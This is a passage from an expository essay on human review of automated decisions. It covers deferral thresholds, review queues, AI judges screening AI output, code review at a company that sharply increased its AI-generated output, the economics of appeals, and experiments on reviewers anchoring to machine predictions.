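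The agency would do better to raise the threshold during the surge, so that only the riskiest cases join the queue, and lower it afterwards. The drawback is that, of two claimants with identical files, one could get a human review and the other a machine decision because they applied in different months.

Appeals form a queue too. If 20 people appeal each day and the staff can handle 21 appeals, the formula gives a mean of one day. If the staff can handle only 18, the backlog grows by two a day. An agency has less control over this queue than over the review queue, because it can change its threshold for review but not the number of people who object. Appeals may also arrive in bursts, for example when a faulty software update produces hundreds of wrong refusals in an afternoon and the people affected object at about the same time. Those with justified appeals remain subject to the wrong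 decision until an official reaches their file.

An agency that combines prior review with appeals needs staff for both. In the 10,000-case example, the staff would receive 100 deferred cases and 14 appeals a day, so a team that can handle 110 would fall behind by four cases a day.

### What to do with a case while it waits

An agency can leave a deferred case undecided or decide it provisionally. Let e be the machine's error share among deferred cases. On an average day in the queue, a provisional decision does e times the daily harm of a wrong decision, while having no decision does the daily harm of waiting. The provisional decision is therefore better when

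$$e \, h_{\text{wrong}} < h_{\text{wait}}.$$

If the machine would get 30% of the deferred cases wrong, and a day under a wrong decision is as harmful as a day with no decision, a provisional decision does 0.3 units of harm a day on average and waiting does 1. Waiting is better only if a day under a wrong decision is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a day with no decision. With a three-week queue in the 10,000-case example, provisional decisions would reduce the harm done during the wait from 21,000 units to 6,300.

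For a new benefit claim, however, waiting already resembles a provisional refusal, because no money arrives in either case. The agency does better to choose the provisional decision with the least expected harm. The woman with the back pay has a 30% chance of qualifying, by the model's estimate. Suppose a day of wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and a day of wrongful payment does 0.1. The expected harm is then 0.3 a day if the agency provisionally refuses her and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if it pays her. The agency should pay her while she waits, even though the machine predicts that she doesn't qualify. On these figures, it should pay anyone whose chance of qualifying is above about 9%. The result depends heavily on the 0.1, which has to include the hardship of repaying the money.

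Some wrong decisions do damage on the first day that a reversal can't repair, such as a fraud accusation that reaches an employer. If this damage is H and the wait is T days, the provisional decision is better only when

$$e\,(h_{\text{wrong}}T + H) < h_{\text{wait}}T.$$

With e = 0.3, both daily harms at 1 and H = 7, a provisional decision is better than waiting for review only if the wait is longer than three days. The calculation also assumes that the provisional decision doesn't influence the reviewer.

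### Deferring fewer cases as the queue grows

Lykouris and Weng build provisional decisions and a growing queue into one model. In each period at most one new post arrives on a platform. The machine can see the post's type, for example text or video, but not its cost, meaning the harm it does per period. The cost is negative if the post is benign, since removing it would be a loss. A post attracts views for a limited lifetime of ℓ periods. The platform makes three decisions:

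1. Classification: it immediately keeps the post if posts of that type have an average cost of zero or less, and otherwise removes it.
2. Admission: it decides whether the post should also join the queue for human review.
3. Scheduling: it decides which waiting post to review next. A reviewer then discovers the true cost and reverses the machine's decision if it was wrong.

Let r be the expected loss per period from the machine's decision. If posts of some type are equally likely to have a cost of +1 or −1, the machine is wrong half the time and r is 0.5. A post that nobody reviews loses rℓ over its lifetime. A post that waits d periods for review loses only rd, up to a maximum of rℓ, but it delays others. The rule admits a post when

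$$\beta\, r\, \ell \;\ge\; Q.$$

The platform uses Q, the number of posts of the same type already in the queue, to estimate the congestion that another post would add. The left side is the loss that an immediate review would avoid, scaled by β = 1/√(Kℓ), where K is the number of types and ℓ is here the longest lifetime of any type. With one type, r = 0.5 and a lifetime of 400 periods, β is 1/20 and the platform admits a post if at most 10 others are waiting. With a lifetime of 10,000 periods, the limit is 50. To schedule reviews, the platform picks the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and reviews its oldest post.

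Many platforms instead use two fixed thresholds, which ignore the queue and can select the wrong posts for review. If every post of one type is very slightly harmful, the type's average harm is close to zero, but reviewers would have almost nothing to correct. Another type may be clearly benign on average and still include a few very harmful posts, which only a reviewer would find.

Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its average regret, which is how much more it loses per period than an idealised platform with the same number of reviewers. The idealised platform knows in advance which posts to send to reviewers and never makes an admitted post wait. In their example, one post arrives every period and reviewers need two periods per post on average. The idealised platform reviews half the posts and loses rℓ/2 per period. A machine-only policy reviews none and loses rℓ, so its average regret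 is rℓ/2.

A human-only policy sends every post to review. Because the queue grows by half a post per period, posts soon wait longer than their lifetimes, and the reviewers spend their days on posts that nobody reads any more. Over a sufficiently long period its regret is at least rℓ/6. The three results are

$$\text{machine-only} \ge \frac{r\ell}{2}, \qquad \text{human-only} \ge \frac{r\ell}{6}, \qquad \text{congestion-aware} = O\!\left(\sqrt{K\ell}+K\right).$$

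The O means that the regret grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from constant factors. If lifetimes are 100 times longer, the regret of either simple policy can grow 100-fold, while the bound for the congestion-aware rule grows about tenfold. No deterministic policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √ℓ, because Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which any such policy has a regret of at least √ℓ/6.

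The square root comes from the choice of β. Posts that never get a review add a loss of at most 1/β, and waiting adds a loss roughly proportional to Kβℓ. A larger β reduces the loss from unreviewed posts but lengthens the queue. At β = 1/√(Kℓ), both terms are proportional to √(Kℓ).

Lykouris and Weng tested the rule in a simulation of 500,000 periods in which capacity repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two. Its regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes between 50 and 500 periods, while five other policies had much higher regret. One of these adjusted its admissions to the current arrival rate and number of reviewers, but not to the length of the queue. It admitted as many posts as the reviewers could handle on average, which left no spare capacity to absorb random fluctuations. Because the parameters were invented, the simulation supports the reasoning but can't show how much a real platform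 would gain.

### Reviews as training data

Reviews also improve the machine, because the platform trains it on the reviewers' decisions. A case that never reaches a reviewer adds no training data. In another example by Lykouris and Weng, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but texts have a lifetime 96 times as long. The machine has the correct figures for texts but no data on videos, so it estimates the average harm of videos at zero and keeps them all. The scheduling rule picks texts because their queue is always longer. With high probability, no reviewer sees a video in the entire simulation, and the machine never gets the data it needs to start removing them.

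A common remedy in machine learning, assuming the highest plausible benefit for options with little data, fails here because even the highest plausible benefit of reviewing one video is smaller than that of reviewing one text. The calculation leaves out the later videos that the machine would classify correctly after seeing a few labels. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for types whose average harm is still uncertain. It holds at most one post and has priority over the main queue. With this queue, the machine in their simulation learned early on that videos were harmful.

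The same problem could arise in a benefits agency that reviews only the claims with the highest immediate savings. If the model makes wrong predictions about self-employed applicants with high confidence, reviewers don't see those claims, and the model gets no labels to correct its errors. Some reviews are therefore worth more than Chow's rule implies.

Lykouris and Weng assume in their model that reviewers always discover the truth, and they leave imperfect reviewers as an open problem. This assumption makes long queues look more worthwhile than they are. In the 10,000-case example, reviewers only halve the errors, so the longest acceptable queue should probably shrink by about half. Wrong reviews would also enter the training data. Lykouris and Weng also assume that a post does the same harm in every period of its life. If most people see a post in its first few hours, a review the next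 day comes too late to prevent much of the harm.

### An AI judge in front of the reviewers

An organisation can also try to relieve its reviewers by having a second AI system check the first one's work. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *When to Screen, When to Bypass*, model a workflow in which AI workers produce outputs such as code or customer replies, an AI judge sends some back for another attempt, and a person must approve every output before release. The judge saves reviewers no time when it passes a bad output, and an AI worker has to redo the job when the judge rejects a good one.

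In their numerical example, 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct ones and passes 20% of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects 31% of all outputs, and 91% of those it passes are correct. Five reviewers can check 50 outputs per unit of time. They would approve 35 of them without the judge and about 46 with it. Ten reviewers, however, could check all 100 outputs the AI workers produce and approve 70 without the judge. Running the judge at full capacity would then reduce approvals to about 64, because the workers would spend part of their time redoing correct work.

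By Lin and Zhang's formulas, the best use of the judge depends on the number of reviewers. With fewer than about 6.2 reviewers, the judge should screen every output. Between 6.2 and 7.2, it should screen as many outputs as it can, and the rest should go directly to people. Between 7.2 and 10, it should screen fewer outputs than it has capacity for, and with 10 or more, the organisation should not use it at all.

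Which tasks should get priority for screening also depends on the type of error the judge makes. Lin and Zhang compare a strict judge with a lenient one. With the strict judge, 95% of approved outputs are correct, but 28% of rejections are mistakes. With the lenient judge, the figures are 85% and 16%. Tasks with the strict judge should get priority when reviewers are scarce, and tasks with the lenient judge should get it when AI workers are scarce.

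This only partly applies to benefit decisions. The model maximises the number of completed tasks without penalising waiting, and its reviewers never make mistakes. Redoing work in the model uses up the AI workers' limited capacity, whereas eligibility software can reassess a claim with almost no extra resources. Redoing work would become a burden again if the software sent claims back to applicants for more documents, because a false rejection would then take up the claimant's time.

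### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies provide evidence on what happens when the work to review grows faster than the number of reviewers. Programmers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

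Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

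This suggests that the capacity for careful review was nearly fixed. It doesn't prove it, because a reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, and the company could have given people more time for reviews.

He and colleagues measured how long the company took from the first saved work on a change until the pull request closed. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth took more than about 66 hours, and that threshold later fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, the threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall threshold fell because the company sent fewer changes through careful review. Part of the remaining delay for commented pull requests may be a selection effect, if people now comment mainly on difficult changes.

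The study found no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors weren't disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found yet, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Reducing review is also less risky in software than in many other settings, because programmers can often undo a bad change.

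The study's evidence is stronger on output than on review. He and colleagues compare how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same, which supports the claim that AI increased output. The evidence on human review is a single downward trend at one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. It can't show how much of the decline came from overload and how much from trust in the automated reviewers, or what would have happened if the company had added human reviewers.

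Human review has held steady in some settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Throughout the period studied, about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI use had a human review. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

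Automated review may not solve the problem of volume either. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, while 13% to 23% let it write review comments autonomously. The survey results did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. The survey's correlations can't establish causation, but the interviews suggest that developers turn to AI review because the volume is already hard to manage.

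## How incentives affect appeals and the effort of reviewers

The 10,000-case example assumed that 40% of people with a wrong decision appeal and that nobody else does. People actually weigh what they could win against the cost and trouble of appealing, and the agency influences both. Because agencies, applicants and reviewers all respond to incentives, the error and appeal rates in the earlier calculations can change once a design is in use.

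### Why appeals can find errors cheaply

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why a legal system may be able to reduce mistakes more cheaply by letting the losing side appeal than by spending more on every trial, for example on better judges or longer hearings. Losers often know whether the first decision was wrong. If mainly those who were wrongly decided against appeal, the higher court spends most of its time on cases that contain errors.

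For this to work, an appeal has to be worth its cost to people with a wrong decision but not to people with a correct one. Let G be the appellant's gain from a reversal and K the total cost of appealing, including time and fees. The chance of a reversal is p_wrong if the first decision was wrong and p_correct if it was right. Someone who cares only about the average result appeals when the chance of reversal times G is more than K. The two groups therefore separate when

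$$p_{\text{correct}}\,G < K < p_{\text{wrong}}\,G.$$

Suppose 400 is at stake, and the chance of reversal is 0.8 for a wrong decision and 0.1 for a correct one. An appeal is then worth 320 to people with a wrong decision and 40 to the others, so only people with a wrong decision appeal if the cost is between 40 and 320. Below 40 everyone appeals, and above 320 nobody does. If only 40 is at stake, an appeal is worth 32 to people with a wrong decision and 4 to the others, so nobody appeals at a cost of 50.

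Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, points out that the state can always use a fee or a subsidy to move the cost of appeal into the range where only people with wrong decisions appeal, as long as appeals overturn errors more often than correct decisions. For the small claim, a subsidy between 18 and 46 would do this. But the ranges for the two claims, 4 to 32 and 40 to 320, don't overlap, so an agency that handles both can't achieve this with a single cost of appeal.

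In this model, appeals are worth having when an appeal costs society less than the harm it prevents on average. In Shavell's example, an error does $500,000 of harm, an appeal costs $150,000 and 80% of appeals against errors succeed. With appeals, an error costs $250,000 on average, which is the cost of the appeal plus a 20% chance of the full harm. Because appeals make errors less costly, it is worth spending less on the accuracy of first decisions. The review threshold in the 10,000-case example rose from 5.1% to 6.7% for the same reason.

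Real courts probably fall well short of this separation. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). If courts reversed wrong decisions with probability 0.8 and correct ones with probability 0.1, only about 21% of these appeals would concern a wrong decision. Perfect separation, in which people appeal only wrong decisions, would fit this failure rate only if courts reversed just a quarter of the errors they reviewed.

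### When the wrong people appeal, or nobody does

The model depends on people recognising errors. Suppose the woman with the back pay gets a one-line refusal and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is wrong. With 400 at stake, an appeal seems to her to be worth 0.3 × 320 + 0.7 × 40 = 124. If appealing costs 150, she doesn't appeal, though she would if she knew the refusal was wrong. A neighbour who was correctly refused, but has the same letter and the same doubts, makes the same choice, so no fee or subsidy can lead only the woman to appeal. A letter that states the income the agency assumed might do so, because each of them could check the figure.

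The condition also compares the cost of an appeal with the possible gain but doesn't account for how much money the claimant has. A cost of 50 is in the right range for a claim of 400, but a claimant with 20 left until the end of the month can't pay it, so a fee meant to discourage weak appeals ends up discouraging appeals from poor people.

When an error favours one side in a lawsuit, the other side can appeal. But Shavell (2006) notes in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that a benefits case often has only one party who can appeal, in which case the threat of an appeal does not prevent decisions that are too generous to that party. Overpayments therefore need audits or prior review.

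Schwartz, in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, raises a more theoretical objection about the judges who decide appeals. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, a judge who knows this should reverse every decision without reading the file. But then every appeal succeeds, so people with correct decisions start appealing too, and the perfect separation between the two groups ends. Shavell proposes that judges be required not to treat an appeal as evidence of an error, a rule courts can support by restricting the evidence to the trial record. Schwartz replies that a rational judge would have no reason to follow this rule once an appeal had arrived. Shavell (1996) did not accept the criticism in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*.

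Officials in a benefits office may notice that most appeals succeed and start granting them without checking them, especially when the queue is long. An agency could test for this by secretly adding some unchallenged decisions to the appeal files.

Schwartz also objects that Shavell treats the cases that reach the first court as fixed. More accurate first decisions could discourage people with weak cases from bringing them, so the model overstates the value of appeals compared with better first decisions. The same may be true of prior review, which could discourage claims that a careful reader would reject. (Researchers have measured such a deterrent effect in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people.)

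### Rules before harm and liability after it

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they try to prevent accidents. They can impose safety rules in advance, or they can make people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal in 1984, identifies four considerations that determine which is better. All four apply to the choice between correcting errors later and reviewing uncertain cases first:

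- Liability works better when private parties know more about the risk than the authority does. The claimant knows that the large payment was back pay, which favours letting her object. If the error is in how the model weighs her file, she can't see it, and the agency has to look for it.
- Liability works worse when the party at fault can't pay for the harm. A government agency usually can pay, but money may come too late to save a home. With overpayments, the claimant may be unable to pay the money back.
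- Liability also works worse when the party at fault is likely to escape a lawsuit. For an agency, this is the chance that nobody challenges a wrong decision.
- Administrative costs usually favour liability, because they arise only after harm. Appeals cost nothing in cases that nobody challenges, whereas prior review costs something in every deferred case, including those the machine would have got right.

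Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and liability deters less if some injurers escape a lawsuit or can't pay. A combination also did best in the 10,000-case example.

### The case for human review only on appeal

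Cohen and colleagues want people involved only on appeal, a proposal they model on the courts and apply mainly to medicine. They argue that this saves money, because human experts are expensive and most people won't appeal. Appellants can also point to facts that the model doesn't use, which helps developers improve it. They think the right to appeal gives people a voice and may increase their trust, and that moral questions can get more careful attention in a few appeals than in a system that tries to automate them. They also argue that involving people in the first decision often makes it worse, because human judges are less consistent than algorithms and may be biased.

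They also argue that people are good at spotting rare but decisive facts, which psychologists call "broken-leg cues" after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. An algorithm that allocates kidneys may be right to consider the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for a patient there.

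The proposal leaves open how much the reviewer should defer to the machine. American appeals courts decide some questions afresh and overturn decisions on others only for clear error. Cohen and colleagues suggest the clear-error test for questions on which the machine may be more accurate, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs attention. They suggest that the reviewer decide afresh when the complaint is that the model itself is unfair. In their example, an algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their medical needs. Black patients tended to cost less in the data, so the algorithm recommended fewer resources for them than for other patients with the same needs.

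An organisation must also decide who hears the appeals. A central team that handles all appeals against one model could build expertise and precedents, as the specialised American court for patent appeals does. It could also notice patterns across cases. If many hospitals use the same model, an outside body could hear appeals from all of them.

To influence how many people appeal, Cohen and colleagues consider charging a flat fee, making losers pay, penalising frivolous appeals, providing free assistants and rewarding winners. Under the separating condition, these measures have quite different effects. If 40 is at stake and an appeal costs 50 in time and travel, a flat fee makes appealing even less worthwhile, but a reward for winners of between 22.5 and 460 would make it worthwhile only for people with a wrong decision. If an appeal costs only 2, a flat fee must be between 2 and 30 to separate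 the groups, whereas a charge on losers can be anywhere between about 2 and 150, because people with a wrong decision rarely have to pay it. Both results assume that people know whether they are in the right, and a charge on losers could deter those who are unsure.

Another option is to let reviewers refuse to hear weak appeals, as the US Supreme Court does. Shavell's 2010 article proposes a less restrictive version, in which appellants could choose between a full appeal and a cheaper preliminary check. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a check costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The check revises the chance of reversal to either 10% or 90%. A check is the best choice when the initial chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%. Below this range the case should end, and above it going straight to a full appeal is better.

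When people decide whether to appeal, they ignore the costs to everyone else, which leads to too many appeals, but they also ignore some of the benefits. If a reversal reveals a fault that affects thousands of other decisions made by the same model, the appellant wins only her own claim. This is a reason to subsidise appeals against automated decisions.

Many of these arguments are weaker against selective prior review than against having a person check every decision, the design Cohen and colleagues mainly criticise. In the 10,000-case example, officials read 1,000 files under selective prior review and 200 under appeals, so appeals still save work, but far less than they would compared with checking all 10,000. The claim that people make first decisions worse is also less persuasive if they decide only the uncertain cases, and people can be inconsistent or biased when they hear appeals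 too.

In the proposal's medical examples, an appeal can come too late. An appeal over who gets a kidney is of little use after another patient has received it. In another example, a machine ranks embryos for fertility treatment, and older patients may want an embryologist to reconsider the ranking because they might not get another chance. That works only if they appeal before the clinic discards or implants an embryo. In such cases, the proposal amounts to review before the decision is carried out, at the patient's request.

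The biased hospital algorithm also shows a limit of appeals. A patient who gets too little help sees only her own result and may not know that others with the same needs get more. If few such patients appeal, even a central team won't see the pattern, but a random audit could reveal it.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the best design depends on the context and that there was little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving people. They present the proposal partly as a call for such research. The proposal is most convincing when the people affected can see the errors and have the means to appeal, and when the decision can wait or be undone.

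### Institutions that profit from errors

So far, we have assumed that the agency wants to make correct decisions. But an insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim and the patient doesn't appeal. Shavell's 2006 article models a decision-maker, such as a judge or a manager, who prefers an outcome other than the correct one and knows what an appeal costs. This decision-maker does best by deviating from the correct decision by slightly less than that cost. Suppose an insurer owes each patient 400, and an appeal costs 50 and always succeeds. The insurer can pay 350 without provoking any appeals. Over 10,000 claims, it keeps 500,000 that it owes to patients, and its record shows no appeals.

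The threat of appeal still helps these patients, who might otherwise get nothing. Shavell shows that a full subsidy would leave the insurer unable to underpay.

Outright refusals can be even more profitable. If losing an appeal only means paying what it owed anyway, the insurer risks little more than its handling costs. Let m be the share of wrongful refusals that end in a reversal and P a penalty for each reversal. Ignoring handling costs, wrongful refusals stop being profitable when

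$$mP > (1-m)\,G.$$

In the 10,000-case example, m was 0.32, so for a claim of 400 the penalty would have to be more than 850. It would have to be more than 4,600 if only 10% appealed, and more than 220,000 if patients challenged wrongful refusals as rarely as the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges they challenge refusals in general (0.2%, with 90% of appeals succeeding). If the insurer pays rewards to successful appellants, the rewards would act as a penalty and also raise m.

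Prior review doesn't solve this problem if the reviewers work for the insurer. The insurer could send doubtful payments to review but issue doubtful refusals automatically, or it could reward reviewers for refusing claims. Outside audits are more promising because they don't depend on patients noticing errors. But as Shavell points out, an auditor has to pay for checks without knowing which decisions are wrong, while an appellant often knows.

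### Applicants who know the threshold

Applicants can adapt too. Suppose people learn that the machine approves any claim it gives at least an 80% chance of qualifying. Some who don't qualify will arrange their files to reach 81%. If 20 of the 100 claims just above the threshold don't qualify, the model is well calibrated there. If 30 more people who don't qualify join them, 50 of 130 claims, or 38%, are wrongly approved. The people wrongly approved won't appeal, and no reviewer will see their files.

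The agency could check some approved claims at random. Shavell's condition for monitoring officials also works for applicants. The penalty times the chance of a check must exceed the gain times the chance of no check. With a gain of 400, the penalty must be above 7,600 if the agency checks 5% of claims, and above 1,600 if it checks 20%. Since a large penalty could ruin someone who made an honest mistake, more checks may be better than harsher penalties.

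Keeping the threshold secret would also make cheating harder, but honest applicants benefit from knowing what causes problems with applications. The woman with the back pay could have attached a note from her employer if she had known that the model misreads one-off payments.

### Reviewers who rely on the machine

Reviewers may work less carefully as the machine improves. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation with an AI that finds the best option with probability E. A worker can also look for it and is more likely to find it with more effort. The worker must choose how hard to try before learning whether the AI has succeeded. If the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only when the AI fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. The worker therefore tries until

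$$(1-E)\,b = \text{marginal cost of effort},$$

where b is the worker's benefit from finding a good option. As E rises, the left side falls, and so does the worker's effort.

For example, suppose the marginal cost rises in proportion to effort, the worker would find the answer 80% of the time without an AI, and the organisation values the worker's choice as highly as the AI's. The worker's success rate is then 0.8 × (1 − E):

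| AI finds the answer | Worker finds the answer | At least one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no AI) | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% |
| 75% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 8% | 91% |

In this example, the organisation is worse off with an AI that succeeds half the time than with no AI. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to make up for the worker's lost effort.

Athey and colleagues consider several remedies. The organisation can give the worker the final say, which increases effort if the worker prefers their own choices to the AI's. It can also use an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or one with a bias the worker dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to avoid its recommendations. The AI should have the final say if it is good enough, or if the worker's interests differ too much from the organisation's.

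The model best describes a person who checks every output. Under selective prior review, the official sees a case only after the machine has failed to decide it, so effort matters every time and the factor 1 − E disappears. An official who receives an appeal also has reason to think the machine may be wrong. This advantage of prior review shrinks if the file shows the machine's best guess, because the official can rely on it instead of making an effort. Reviewers can do the same with a provisional decision if they can see it.

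A right to appeal could also change how carefully officials review deferred cases. Shavell notes in a 2003 chapter that judges who dislike being overturned try harder to avoid errors, if appeals overturn errors more often than correct decisions. But an official who expects someone else to correct mistakes might take less care.

Athey and colleagues present no data. The worker in their model calculates the value of effort and does not get tired or rush to meet a quota. The worker also either finds the answer or knows that the search has failed, whereas a real reviewer can be confident and wrong.

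## Controlled experiments on how accurately people review hard cases

In the 10,000-case example, reviewers decided 85% of the deferred cases correctly and the machine 70%, but both figures were invented. Experiments can show whether real reviewers are more accurate than the machine by a similar margin.

A claim with an illegible payslip is hard for people as well as for the machine. Deferral also changes the mix of outcomes, so an official who is used to granting nine claims in ten may go on doing so when only half of the deferred claimants qualify. If officials can see the machine's answer, their own judgement may shift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring.

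### Retinal images and wildlife photographs

The gain that Raghu and colleagues found on retinal photographs came from a simulation. Several doctors had graded each image separately, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on an answer. To estimate what deferral would achieve, the researchers drew from the separate grades and took the majority when they drew more than one for an image.

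Doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the images, so the results depended heavily on which images they reviewed. Sending them the images on which the algorithm was least certain outperformed both full automation and doctors alone. Selecting images with two extra models, one predicting the algorithm's errors and one predicting disagreement among doctors, worked better. Ranking images by the true difference in error between doctors and the algorithm worked much better still, but that difference could not be known in practice.

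The doctors had graded these images without a machine deferring any to them, so the simulation assumes that a doctor treats a deferred image like any other.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to decide whether each picture contained an animal. Over all pictures, the model was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The researchers set the thresholds so that the model deferred 1,297 of roughly 150,000 pictures, or about 1%. The model was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

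They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred pictures. Equal numbers of pictures came with no message about the model, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of the pictures. That is far below 96.1%, but the higher figure comes from different people, volunteers on a wildlife project. Pictures that the model got wrong also tended to be harder for people. When participants could not see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance.

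The note about the deferral raised accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took it as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't measure how long people spent.

The participants' 12-point lead over the model on the 80 test pictures overstates their advantage on deferred pictures as a whole. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all deferred pictures. Adjusting for that difference raises the participants' accuracy from 61.9% to about 63% and reduces their lead to about 5 points. Since the model deferred fewer than 1% of pictures, a 5-point lead would improve accuracy over the whole collection by about 0.05 percentage points.

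Seeing the model's prediction made people worse on average. On pictures that the model had right, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and on pictures that it had wrong, it lowered accuracy by 8.7. Participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so a correct prediction had fewer minds to change. If e is the machine's error share among the cases under review, showing its answer changes accuracy by

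$$5.1\,(1-e) - 8.7\,e$$

percentage points, which is positive only when e is below about 37%. By these figures, an agency whose machine would get 30% of deferred cases wrong should show its answer, for a gain of about one point, and an agency at 50% should hide it. The exact numbers belong to one task and to untrained participants. But the same answer can be useful on ordinary cases and harmful on deferred ones, because e is higher there.

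Two experts who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew about the deferral. Bondi and colleagues still doubt that their results will hold for other data and other kinds of reviewer, and later work on doctors supports that doubt.

### When the machine answers only part of the question

A benefit claim involves several questions, and software might settle the claimant's identity and address but leave her income to a human reviewer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied a medical equivalent. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using case files. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination, so each file required three treatment decisions.

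Every clinician first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, 125 clinicians saw a model's score for all three diseases. The other 134 saw only some of the scores, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". This second group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral gave no hint about whether the patient had the disease.

The results below cover only the diseases on which the model would defer.

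| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatment but did not get it | Got treatment without needing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All scores, mostly wrong ones | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Deferral message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores prevented the extra needless treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The seven-point difference between accuracy with the deferral message and accuracy without AI could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, and in this condition a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one. Clinicians may have taken a hidden score to mean that the disease was absent, despite the instructions, or the diseases with a visible score may have come to mind more easily.

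Missed treatment rose by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, and by 13 points among the others. This suggests training might help, but the groups were too small for a firm comparison, and the clinicians who had used such software were also older and more often physicians.

Jabbour and colleagues chose the deferrals by looking up the correct diagnoses. They withheld every wrong score and just enough correct ones to make up about 11% of those withheld. The clinicians' 55% is far above what the machine would have achieved on these decisions only because of this selection. A real confidence threshold would let some wrong scores through and withhold more correct ones, so the experiment can show how people react to a deferral but not how much a deferral system gains. The clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part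 of the difference.

The risk for an agency is that an official sees the confirmed identity and address of the woman with the back pay, finds nothing next to her income and moves on. Deferring the whole file would avoid this but would mean more work per case.

### Judging before or after seeing the machine's answer

If the machine's answer anchors reviewers, an obvious remedy is to have them judge the case before showing them the answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tried this in two experiments on criminal cases, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

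In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three cases and rated the defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave a rating that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group judged first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating.

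In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing the AI's rating (49 of 74) gave the correct rating, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong one. But after the first group saw the AI's rating and made a final choice, only 43.2% (32 of 74) were correct, which did not differ significantly from the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 10 of the 74 ended up with the AI's rating, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", which was also wrong.

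The second experiment had 260 participants, nine clearer cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Again, the order made no significant difference to the decisions people made once they had seen the wrong rating. About 30% of each group were right on all three misleading cases. Showing correct ratings first had helped people in the first experiment, but it did not in the second.

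So asking officials to write down their own view is not enough if they can revise it after seeing the machine's. Selective prior review can avoid this problem by never showing officials the machine's answer. Agudo and colleagues instead suggest having one person decide, the AI give a second opinion and another person rule on any disagreement. This would require a second reviewer for every disputed file.

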